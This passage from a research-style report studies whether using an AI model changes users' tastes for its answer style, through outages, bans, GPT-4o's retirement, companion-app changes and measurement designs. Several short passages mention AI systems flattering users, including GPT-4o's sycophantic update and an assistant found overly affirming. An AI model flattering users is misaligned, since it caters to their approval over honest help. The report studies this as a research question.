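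People may object to losing a model because they have come to prefer its style of answer. They may also object for reasons that have little to do with induced taste, such as attachment to it as a companion, a decline in their own skills, or the fact that prompts they have perfected no longer work. Asking them to choose between unlabelled answers from the old and new models would help isolate their taste in style, but it would not show whether they had that taste before they used the old model.

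### Outages at a customer-support company

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the gradual introduction of an AI model that suggested replies. Access to the model raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. They used outages to test whether agents had learned from the suggestions or only depended on them.

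The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. During large outages, agents who had been using the AI still completed chats about 15–25% faster than before they had it. The gain was small if the outage came after one month of use and larger after three. It appeared among agents who had followed many of the AI's suggestions from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

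This suggests that agents had gained a lasting skill. The evidence is limited because outages were rare, customers may have brought different problems during them, and agents chose how closely to follow the AI. The analysis also measured chat length, which doesn't provide direct evidence about attachment or taste.

Agents accepted more suggestions over time. Those who were initially the most reluctant accepted fewer than 20% in their first month, and their acceptance rate had risen by more than half by the fifth. They may have come to value the AI's suggestions, or they may have begun to rely on them too much. What agents wrote during outages, when they had no suggestions to copy, could help show whether they had adopted the AI's style.

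Researchers can also arrange an interruption, as in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who went without language models for four days. Diaries and interviews can show what people miss, which a log of chat times can't. But the most attached users may refuse to take part, as METR's experience suggests.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 interrupted access nationwide for four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) analysed the work of more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered. However, Bonabi and colleagues report that a 2024 version of the study, covering four days before and after the ban, found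 no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output.

Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They argue that a few days are too short to capture effects on software projects. Both studies measured work, and output may have fallen only because a useful tool was missing, not because people had lost skill, become attached to ChatGPT or come to prefer its style.

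Some people may also have kept using ChatGPT during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their checks that such tools and rival AI models probably had little effect on their results. Evasion could matter more in a study of preferences, because the people who liked ChatGPT most had the most reason to get around the ban.

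A developer could use a similar ban to study how quickly an induced taste fades. At the rate used earlier, 0.025 a day, about half of the taste would remain after four weeks. Before the ban and again on the day it ended, the developer could ask users inside and outside the country to choose between stored answers. But publicity around the ban could also change people's trust in the assistant, and the comparison would not separate that effect from fading.

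### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. After protests, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's style. The need for more time concerns routines and skill, while the preference for GPT-4o's style may concern taste.

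In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Some of the anger was about losing a choice. Posts that mentioned this loss were more likely than others to make demands about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express attachment. Lai relates this to reactance, people's tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom. Reactance could make people demand an old model even if they would not choose its answers in an unlabelled test.

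Wu covered both episodes with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, which GPT-4o mini sorted into categories. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 11% personalised support or a shared history. Each post could give up to two main reasons. Of the posts that mentioned style or quality, only about one in ten gave no other reason and 42% also mentioned trust or the relationship, so taste is hard to separate from attachment even in users' own accounts.

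Users who complain about a new model's style may also be complaining about its quality. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) sorted Japanese and English comments on the replacement of GPT-4o. In one, a user wanted the earlier model back because the new one struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Such a user may simply want correct answers, as they did before using GPT-4o.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. The researchers put GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each. An automated judge gave all three almost the same average empathy score, 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

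Users may therefore have missed a particular companion or a familiar manner more than empathy. But no humans rated the answers, and the scores were so close to the maximum that they may have hidden differences users noticed. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o for many subscribers.

A change of model can disrupt people's habits too. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that users' phrasing of requests had become fairly stable by their last sessions with GPT-3.5, then became about as varied as a typical new user's when they moved to GPT-4. A developer that collected ratings just after an upgrade might mistake the effort of relearning for a preference for the old model. But these users chose to switch, and people forced to switch may react differently.

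We can't tell from these studies how many users had acquired a taste for GPT-4o's style. People who post under a protest hashtag are unusual, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure doesn't measure acquired taste either, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and those who did may have liked its style from the start.

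### Distress when AI companions change

Changes to companion apps provide stronger evidence of attachment. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 cases in which a company altered or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of them, it compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before the change with posts from the 14 days after, using unrelated communities to account for wider trends. In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. The rise in stress then faded at a rate that would cancel it in about two weeks, though this rate is uncertain.

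Several forms of distress rose more when a change removed something the relationship depended on. Do and colleagues put the removal of GPT-4o in this category, but not its sycophantic update of April 2025, which changed the model's manner without removing it. This pattern fits attachment to the model better than a preference for its style. But the researchers tracked communities, not individuals, so distress may have faded either because people adjusted or because the most upset users stopped posting. They also mostly selected cases that had provoked complaints, which could exaggerate the average reaction.

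A company's response to complaints can create a useful comparison. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role play after an order from Italy's data protection authority. De Freitas and colleagues found mourning and worse mental health in users' posts. On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the old version. People who joined just before and just after 1 February were probably similar, but only the earlier group could go back.

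Researchers could compare the two groups to estimate the effect of having the old version available. They would need to include everyone eligible, because those who went back were probably the most attached. News of the order, which came on 3 February, may also have changed who joined, so only people who signed up within a few days of the cut-off would be closely comparable.

Model retirements sometimes create similar differences in timing. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that customers on its Enterprise plan kept access to GPT-5 models until 19 February 2026, six days after the main retirement date. Enterprise users differ from other users in many ways, so comparing the two groups would provide only weak evidence. A developer could instead randomly assign users different retirement dates, then ask people who had lost the model and similar people who still had it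 to choose between the same unlabelled answers.

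## Measurement evidence: whether a changed rating is a changed taste

Suppose a randomized experiment shows that six months with a warm assistant changed how people rate its answers. Their tastes may still be the same. The table lists what else the exposure could have changed and, for each possibility, an observation that would distinguish it from a change in taste.

| What exposure changed | Effect on ratings | Observation that would tell it from taste |
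|---|---|---|
| Skill at prompting | Users get better answers | The difference disappears when everyone judges the same stored answers |
| Knowledge of the model's errors | Users doubt answers that newcomers believe | The difference disappears when everyone learns which answers are correct |
| Expectations | Users compare answers with a different standard | The difference shrinks when researchers tell users what kind of answer to expect |
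| Use of the rating scale | The same opinion gets a different number | Ratings change, but choices between two answers do not |
| Boredom | A familiar style loses its appeal | The appeal returns after a break |
| Taste | Users like a style more or less than they used to | The change appears in blind choices between equally accurate answers, and carries over to human-written text or outlasts a break |

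Several of these can happen together. For example, long-tenured Claude users may have a higher success rate because they are better at prompting, and the warm models' lead may have shrunk during the four-week trial because participants got bored.

### A fixed set of answers

The simplest tool is a fixed panel, a stored set of requests and answers that every participant judges. Because everyone judges the same answers, skill at prompting can't explain differences in their ratings. Most of the panel should be pairs of answers that give the same facts in different styles. A few answers should contain known errors. If experienced users mark down the answers with errors more than newcomers do, they have learned where the model goes wrong.

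People also change their minds for no particular reason, and a developer needs to know how often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with 74% agreement where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small, and some of the changed verdicts may have moved only to "about the same", but the result suggests that much apparent change is noise.

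This noise can look like conversion. Suppose 200 users compare a warm and a plain answer, and 100 choose each. A month later, 32% of each group switch by chance. A developer who followed only those who first chose the plain answer would find that 32 of them now preferred the warm one. But another 32 switched the other way, so the overall share is still 50%. The developer should compare the shares in exposed and unexposed groups rather than count converts.

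Some ratings may not reflect a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of AI answers. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the content gave people no basis for a preference in 25 of these cases, and that in another 14 cases people had probably formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what they noticed. For example, one person gave a score of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

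Inconsistency in ratings does not always average out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. If months of use made people rate answers more hastily, their average rating could change without any change in taste.

### Blind choices between pairs

Choices between two answers avoid the problem of scale use. Suppose someone rates a warm answer 70 and a plain one 65. Six months later, she uses more of the scale and rates them 80 and 70. Both ratings have risen and the warm answer's lead has doubled, but she may like the two answers as much as before. Subtracting one rating from the other does not correct for her spreading her scores out. Her choice between the two depends only on which she likes more, so a change in how she uses the scale does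 not affect it.

Expectations are different because they can change how much a user likes an answer. Suppose she at first values the plain answer at 65 and the warm one at 60, and chooses the plain one. After months of encouragement from the assistant, she takes a plain answer as a sign that it has misunderstood her, and values it at only 55. She now chooses the warm one, which is still worth 60 to her. If her expectations had instead lowered both values by 10 points, she would still have chosen the plain one. Pairwise choices therefore cancel the effect of expectations that apply equally to both answers, but not of those that apply to only one.

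Researchers can test whether a choice reflects an expectation or a changed taste by telling a random half of participants that both answers come from an assistant designed to be brief. If exposed users who are told this go back to choosing the plain answer, an expectation was probably responsible. If they still choose the warm one, a change of taste is more likely.

Choices can also mislead if exposure makes people more decisive. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a lead of 0.5 points has a 62% chance of winning. If practice halves the randomness in people's choices, the effect is the same as doubling the lead, and the chance rises to 73%. That 11-point rise would look like a stronger taste. Repeating some pairs would help to identify the cause, because the more decisive group would also agree with its own earlier choices more often. Greater decisiveness can't reverse a person's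 usual choice, so a reversal is better evidence of a changed taste than a larger majority is.

Ratings and choices can conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose one option but rated the rejected one higher. A shift that appears in both measures is therefore more convincing than a shift in only one.

Participants should not know which model wrote which answer, so that they don't vote out of loyalty to a model or anger at losing it. After the protests over the replacement of GPT-4o, an anonymous developer built a public website for blind comparisons. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes how visitors voted between unlabelled answers to the same prompt, then learned which model they had favoured. But someone who has used GPT-4o every day for a year may still recognise its style. Researchers can ask participants to guess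 the source of each answer, and check whether the preference also appears on pairs where they can't tell.

### Anchoring vignettes

Sometimes researchers have only ratings, for example of how satisfied people are with their own assistant. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduces a way to correct such ratings for differences in how people use the scale. Respondents rate themselves and several imaginary people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so researchers attribute differences between two groups' ratings of them to how the groups use the scale.

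For an assistant, the vignettes could describe three imaginary users. One gets a wrong answer, one a correct answer on the second attempt, and one a correct answer at once. Participants rate from 1 to 10 how well the assistant served each of them, then rate how well their own assistant serves them. In this invented example, Maya is a new user, while Tom and Priya have used the assistant for a year.

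| | Wrong answer | Correct on second attempt | Correct at once | Own assistant | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Tom | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Priya | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The corrected position records where the person's own rating falls among their ratings of the vignettes. It is 1 if their own rating is below the lowest vignette, 2 if equal to it, 3 if between the lowest and the middle one, and so on up to 7 if above the highest. Tom and Priya both give their assistant a 5, two points less than Maya. Tom gives everything lower numbers than Maya does, but like her he places his assistant between the second and third vignettes. Priya uses the scale as Maya does, so her lower rating means she is less satisfied.

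The correction can reverse a result. When King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in government, the Chinese respondents reported more, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election and China had nothing comparable. After the correction, Mexico ranked higher. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of an imaginary man who can't vote and "suffers in silence".

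The method assumes that people apply the same standard to the vignettes as to themselves, and that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, which covers older adults in eight countries in Africa and Asia, reports that both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries. Either could also fail when people rate an assistant. Someone might forgive a mistake by a stranger's assistant but not the same mistake by her own, and a new user might see a second attempt as a failure when an experienced user would see it as a normal part of the conversation.

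Vignettes can also be unreliable over time. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, asked patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate 16 vignettes, then repeat the task three to six months later. Among the 93 who did, average ratings changed significantly for only three vignettes, but individuals' first and second ratings showed only poor to fair agreement. Using vignettes to correct one person's ratings could therefore add more noise than it removes, even when group averages are fairly stable.

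The content of the vignettes also matters in a study of taste. If they described warm and plain assistants, a growing taste for warmth would change how people rate the vignettes, and the correction would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Vignettes about accuracy avoid this problem.

### Response shift in health surveys

Health researchers have studied a similar problem, which they call response shift, for decades because seriously ill patients sometimes report a stable or improving quality of life. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) define it as occurring when a change in what the survey is meant to measure does not fully explain a change in people's answers.

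The term comes from a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues evaluated a programme to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but described the programme as beneficial in interviews. The researchers suspected that the programme had changed participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic. They proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again at the end, so that the before and after ratings use the same standard.

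Vanier and colleagues describe three kinds of change that can produce a response shift, and each has a counterpart among users of an assistant.

| Change | Example from health | Counterpart for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration: the scale means something different | After a kidney stone, a patient rates the same back pain 3 instead of 5 | A user who has seen excellent answers gives a good one 70 instead of 80 |
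| Reprioritisation: some aspects matter more | After an accident, relationships matter more than physical ability | Warmth matters more to a user than brevity |
| Reconceptualisation: the thing itself means something different | After depression, a patient counts exhaustion as part of mental health | A user starts to count encouragement as part of being helpful |

Reprioritisation is the closest to a change of taste. Reconceptualisation is harder to detect because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who has consistently taken "helpful" to mean "encouraging" will pass any test of consistency. Researchers can ask participants what they took "helpful" to mean, or avoid the word and ask which answer they would rather receive.

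If a developer still has the first conversation, it can improve on the original then-test by having users reread the old answer. Patients have to remember how they felt, and those who expect to have improved may remember their past as worse than it was. Suppose a user rated an answer 80 on her first day, and six months later she rates the same answer 70 and a new one 74. Her rating has fallen 6 points since the first day, but by her present standard the new answer is 4 points better than the old one.

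Health researchers would usually want to remove the 10-point fall in her rating of the old answer because they are studying the patient's health, but a study of induced preferences has to explain that fall. The then-test isolates the change in the user, but blind choices between stored answers are still needed to show how much of that change is taste.

The health studies give some idea of how large each kind of change can be. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies. Of these, 130 detected a response shift, but only 16% of the 4,868 effects tested showed one. Typical recalibration effects were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, while the other two kinds rarely exceeded 0.15. If ratings of an assistant had a standard deviation of 20 points, a typical recalibration effect would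 be 4 to 6 points, and the other two kinds would rarely exceed 3. These sizes may not transfer, because a serious illness is a far greater upheaval than a new chatbot, but they suggest that a change in how people use the scale could easily hide or imitate a modest change of taste.

Asking people whether their standards have changed is not a reliable test. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that used interviews. In ten, the researchers acknowledged other possible explanations for their findings. Some patients had forgotten earlier changes, and others could not describe how their idea of a good life had changed.

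### Ratings revised after the event

People may also revise a rating because they have found out whether the answer was any good. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension through which eight people rated conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini soon after they happened. If a participant later received a related email, the extension showed the conversation again with a prompt to re-rate it. Over two weeks, participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

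Their trust in the answer fell in 32 cases, rose in 8 and stayed the same in 31. Trust was the only one of the five aspects compared that showed a statistically significant change, and only barely (p = 0.045). If the five tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result more than a fifth of the time.

Some of the changes are easier to understand from the interviews than from the numbers. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy as ChatGPT had described it, then lowered the rating after a colleague replied that the policy no longer existed. This person presumably wanted a correct answer both times and had learned that this one was wrong. Another participant raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject. In both cases the rating changed because of new information, not a change in taste.

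Other revisions are harder to interpret. An email on the same subject doesn't prove someone had acted on the advice. One participant said the repeated surveys had drawn attention to how often the AI was overly affirming. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight. A comparison group that re-rated the same conversations after two days, without any related event, would have shown how much ratings drift anyway.

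### Human-written text and breaks

If exposure has changed people's general taste for a style, they should also judge human writing differently. Researchers could show participants pairs of letters or emails written by people, one warm and one plain. Participants' knowledge of a model's errors and expectations about how an assistant behaves would be irrelevant. But the test can miss a real change, because someone may come to enjoy encouragement from software without wanting more of it from colleagues.

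A comparison needs human writing of similar quality and readers with similar backgrounds. The 2025 study *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compares judgments by people with a graduate degree in creative writing and by other college-educated readers. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the trained writers strongly preferred human prose (an odds ratio of 0.13 for AI on writing quality, where 1 means no preference), while the general readers preferred the AI's (1.82). With a fine-tuned AI, both groups favoured the AI's writing, the general readers by a wider margin. If one group in a study of exposure had more trained writers, the resulting difference in ratings could look like an effect of using AI.

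Researchers could test other explanations by giving everyone a neutral model for several weeks, then repeating the blind choices. During this break, boredom with a style should ease and expectations should adjust to the neutral model. Users would still know about the errors, so the test with human writing is a useful addition. Tastes can also fade, so a change that disappears during the break may still have been a real change in taste.

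### Reviewers who acquire a taste

McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, studied how tastes develop with experience, using 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films. They divided experience into five levels and fitted a separate model of people's ratings to each. Reviewers could move up at their own pace or stay at one level, but could not move down. An algorithm assigned reviews to levels in whatever way best predicted the ratings.

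To find acquired tastes, the researchers subtracted a product's score among beginners from its score among experts, the most experienced reviewers. On the site RateBeer, the two groups' scores differed by up to half a star. Beginners rated almost all lagers higher than experts did, while experts gave higher ratings to almost all strong ales, which are hoppier and more bitter. The groups mostly agreed on which products were good and bad, but experts rated the good ones higher and the bad ones lower.

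Experts and beginners did not differ significantly in their average rating or in how widely they spread their ratings, which counts against the explanation that they used the rating scale differently. A calendar trend is also unlikely to explain the changed ratings. The model in which each person developed at their own pace predicted people's most recent reviews with 10% less error on average than its nearest competitor, in which the whole community changed together.

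The study can't establish that drinking more beer caused the change. Reviewers who later left the site had gained experience more slowly than those who stayed, so attrition affected who became an expert. Because the model allows movement in only one direction, any shared drift would count as experience, including a habit of praising what other enthusiasts praise. McAuley and Leskovec treat "experience" as an interpretation of the model's results, and they do not argue that experts' ratings are better.

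### Whether induced preferences deserve less weight

An induced taste is not necessarily bad. People learn to appreciate bitter beer, difficult films and concise prose, and are often glad they did. Topp and colleagues note that in health research, too, it is debatable whether response shift is a bias or a desirable adaptation to illness.

A developer still has to decide how to use the result. One way to express the choice is with a weight w:

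preference used in training = native preference + w × induced preference

The user's native preference for the warm answer was 50% and their present preference is 70%, so the developer trains on 70% if w = 1, 60% if w = 0.5, and 50% if w = 0.

The main argument for giving induced preferences a low weight is that full weight creates a feedback loop between versions, rewarding a developer for changing what people want as well as for providing it. The developer also has a commercial interest in the result. Induced preferences may also be what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people form, without noticing, to suit the options they have. Someone who has only ever had a warm assistant may prefer warmth for that reason. Newcomers, who have not acquired the taste, will also have to use a model trained on the preferences of people who have.

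One argument for giving induced preferences full weight is that the tastes people had before using the assistant also came from somewhere, such as school, work, advertising and perhaps a rival's assistant, and it is not obvious why those influences deserve more respect. Experienced users also know more about what living with a style is like, whereas a newcomer's choice may reflect surprise. Experienced users will also be the ones using the next version, and those who now find plain answers cold will have a worse time with them, whatever the cause.

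Exposure can also teach people to dislike things, and giving every induced preference a low weight would discount those dislikes too. Suppose new users pick a flattering answer 60% of the time, but after a year of flattery they pick it only 40% of the time. If induced preferences got no weight (w = 0), the developer would use the 60% figure and train the next model to flatter people who had learned to see through it. Anyone who wants to discount an induced taste for warmth but keep a learned dislike of flattery needs a reason other than exposure, because exposure caused both.

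One proposal is to ask users whether they endorse the change on reflection. The developer could tell the user in the example that she now picks warm answers 70% of the time, while similar people who never had the warm model pick them 50% of the time, and then ask which preference she wants the assistant to follow. A beer drinker would probably be content to learn that tasting many beers had changed her palate, but someone who learned that an assistant had made her dependent on praise might not be.

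The difficulty is that the person reflecting is the one whose preferences have changed. Bob, who came to believe the conspiracy theories he was shown, would endorse his new beliefs. People may also accept whatever description of themselves they are given, as the participants in *PRISM-X* may have done with their own old statements. The developer could reduce this problem by asking new users in advance whether they would welcome such a change, then asking again after it had happened and after a break. If people approved each time, there would be little reason to discount the preference. If they objected beforehand but approved afterwards, the answers would be inconclusive, because exposure might have produced the approval.

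Evidence about how people's lives are going could help in such cases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adapting established well-being questionnaires, some of which measure satisfaction while others measure personal growth and a sense of purpose. If a taste for warmth came with worse decisions or fewer friendships, a developer would have a reason to give it less weight, regardless of where it came from.

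## A combined study for an assistant, with sample sizes

A large developer could combine the existing designs to measure an induced taste for a style of answer. The study below illustrates this with invented results.

Suppose a developer has a terse model, X, and a warm one, Y, whose answers are equally accurate and about equally long. The developer invites new users to join a paid experiment in which they may receive different versions. Before their first conversation, volunteers choose between a warm and a plain answer in several unlabelled pairs. The developer then randomly assigns their accounts to three groups.

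| Group | Days 1–87 | Days 88–90 | Days 91–120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-exposed | Y | Y | X |
| Newly exposed | X | Y | X |
| X only | X | X | X |

On day 90 everyone judges the same new set of unlabelled pairs, with memory switched off. On day 120 some of them judge another set. Everyone spends the last month on X because moving them all to Y would expose the other groups to Y, whose effect the developer wants to measure.

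Three days with Y give the newly exposed users time to get over their initial surprise. The developer can also draw smaller newly exposed groups after one and two months, and compare each with a random part of the long-exposed group to see whether the effect is still growing. Sadeghi and colleagues treat the latest estimate as the long-term effect only if the trend has levelled off before the experiment ends.

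The developer assigns accounts because unstable user identifiers can produce apparent long-term effects (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, 2016).

### Reading the results

Suppose that on day 90 the long-exposed users pick the warm answer 57% of the time, the newly exposed users 54% and the X-only users 53%. Three months with Y instead of X have then raised the preference for warmth by 4 percentage points, before any correction for users who left. The first few days with Y account for 1 point and longer use for the other 3. The baseline is continued use of X, so the result does not show what people would prefer without any AI.

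The stored pairs can't measure skill at prompting, because nobody writes a request. Ratings of people's own conversations are a poor substitute, since a better model may encourage people to attempt harder tasks, which are less likely to succeed. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that both write a usable routine email 90% of the time. One more often writes an excellent email, so its users go on to ask for more difficult ones. It succeeds on 70% of those, compared with 30% for the other model. Yet over two rounds the better model's overall success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the other, because a much larger share of its requests were difficult.

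The developer can test skill by giving every participant the same task, such as getting the assistant to draft an email rescheduling a meeting. It then runs all their requests through one model and has other people judge the answers without knowing who wrote each request.

| Pattern of results | Explanation it points to |
|---|---|
| Long-exposed users pick the warm answer more often than both other groups, have changed since their own first-day choices, and still differ on day 120 | Induced taste |
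| All groups choose alike on the stored pairs, but long-exposed users' requests get better answers from the same model | Skill |
| Newly exposed users differ from X-only users, but long-exposed users do not | Novelty |
| The long-exposed users who remain already picked the warm answer more often on their first day, and have not changed since | Attrition |

A gap can have several causes at once. If the remaining long-exposed users had picked the warm answer 55% of the time on their first day, and the remaining X-only users 53%, half of the 4-point gap would have been there from the start. If the gap disappears by day 120, users' expectations could have adjusted or their tastes could have faded.

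Some companies deal with novelty by discarding early data. One platform told Sigerson and colleagues that it ignores the first few days of an experiment. Li points out that this can make people's ratings of their own conversations harder to compare, because it gives more weight to later requests, by which time the two models' users may be asking for very different things. Judgments of stored pairs avoid this problem.

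### How many raters the study needs

The number of raters depends on the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. If each person makes one choice,

raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who pick the warm answer and d is the difference between the groups, both written as fractions. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if there is one. For a 2-point difference near 50%, the formula gives

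2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004 = 9,800

Halving the difference quadruples the number of raters.

| True difference | Raters per group | Users per group if 1% leave a rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 | 16 million |

The 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI shows that a developer can randomise people's use of an assistant for weeks. But it ended with about 330 people per assigned topic. With groups of that size and one choice per person, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more.

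Asking each person to judge several pairs reduces the number of raters needed, but only up to a point, because one person's choices are correlated. Li and Yu's formula for repeated days also works for repeated pairs. If the correlation between a person's choices is 0.2, having each person judge 20 pairs cuts the number of raters needed to detect a 2-point difference from 9,800 to about 2,400. Adding more pairs per person could not reduce it below about 2,000. A larger set of pairs also makes the result less dependent on the quirks of a few answers.

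First-day choices can also reduce the number of raters needed. Li and Yu show that data from before an experiment narrows the margin of error by accounting for lasting differences between people. If first-day and later scores have a correlation of 0.6, the developer needs 36% fewer raters (0.6² = 0.36), or about 1,500. Both correlations are assumptions, and the developer would need a pilot study to estimate them.

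The follow-up on day 120 may need more people than the main measurement. If a taste fades at the rate used earlier, 0.025 a day, 47% of it remains after 30 days. A 4-point gap would shrink to 1.9 points, and detecting it with one choice per person would take about 11,000 raters per group instead of 2,500. With a small follow-up group, the study could easily fail to detect a taste that had lasted.

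### Why invite people to rate

An invited panel requires far fewer users than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a developer already collects, though using those ratings might save money. If 1% of users left a rating, getting 10,000 raters would require a million users in each group. If 76% of panel participants are still answering on day 90, the developer has to start with about 13,200 people per group to end with 10,000. If 40% of those invited agree to take part, that means about 33,000 invitations per group.

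Users rarely rate answers. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 professional developers using a coding assistant inside Google rated about 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a public AI reviewing tool voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments it showed them, or 2.5%. These are shares of answers, and the share of users who ever leave a rating could be higher.

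Nam and colleagues found more feedback by having a language model look for satisfaction or frustration in users' next messages. The model detected these in about 8% of turns, mostly as frustration, and its labels matched human judgments in 75% of a sample. Frustration is weak evidence of a user's tastes when the complaint is that code doesn't work.

Adding more users would not remove the bias that comes from people choosing which answers to rate. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also records a reaction to only one answer, and in this study users must choose between two styles.

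### Bounding the effect of departures

Paying people to answer even after they stop using the assistant would reduce attrition, but some would still drop out. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, showed how to calculate how much unequal dropout between groups could have changed a result. He studied Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the training affected who had a job.

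Suppose 80% of the long-exposed group and 76% of the X-only group answer on day 90. The method assumes that anyone who would answer after using X would also answer after using Y. The long-exposed group then contains some extra people who would have been missing if they had used X. Their share of those who answered is

(80% − 76%) / 80% = 5%

Nobody can tell which 5 of every 100 long-exposed people who answered are the extra ones, so the method uses the two extreme cases. Of those 100 people, 57 picked the warm answer. If all 5 extra people picked it, the share among the other 95 is 52/95, or 54.7%. If none of them did, it is 57/95, or 60%. The share in the X-only group was 53%, so the effect of exposure is between 1.7 and 7 percentage points.

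With 10,000 raters in the smaller group, random error would widen this range by about 1.5 points at each end, so the lower end would be barely above zero. The range applies only to people who would answer whichever model they used.

Different assumptions about the missing people give very different ranges, here before random error.

| Assumption about missing people | Whom the result covers | Effect of exposure |
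|---|---|---|
| They resemble those who answered in the same group | Everyone assigned | 4 points |
| Y keeps everyone whom X would keep | People who would answer after using either model | 1.7 to 7 points |
| They could have chosen either answer | Everyone assigned | −18.7 to 25.3 points |

In Job Corps, the method put the effect on wages 90 weeks after assignment between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though about 54% of wages were missing. The width of the range depends mainly on how much the groups differ in their share of missing data, not on how much is missing overall.

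Lee's method assumes that the choice of model affects departures in only one direction, which is doubtful when one model is warm and the other terse. In the earlier holdout example, 60% of each group stayed, but different kinds of people left each group. Because retention was equal, Lee's method would trim nobody and estimate an effect of 10.7 points, when the true effect was 4.

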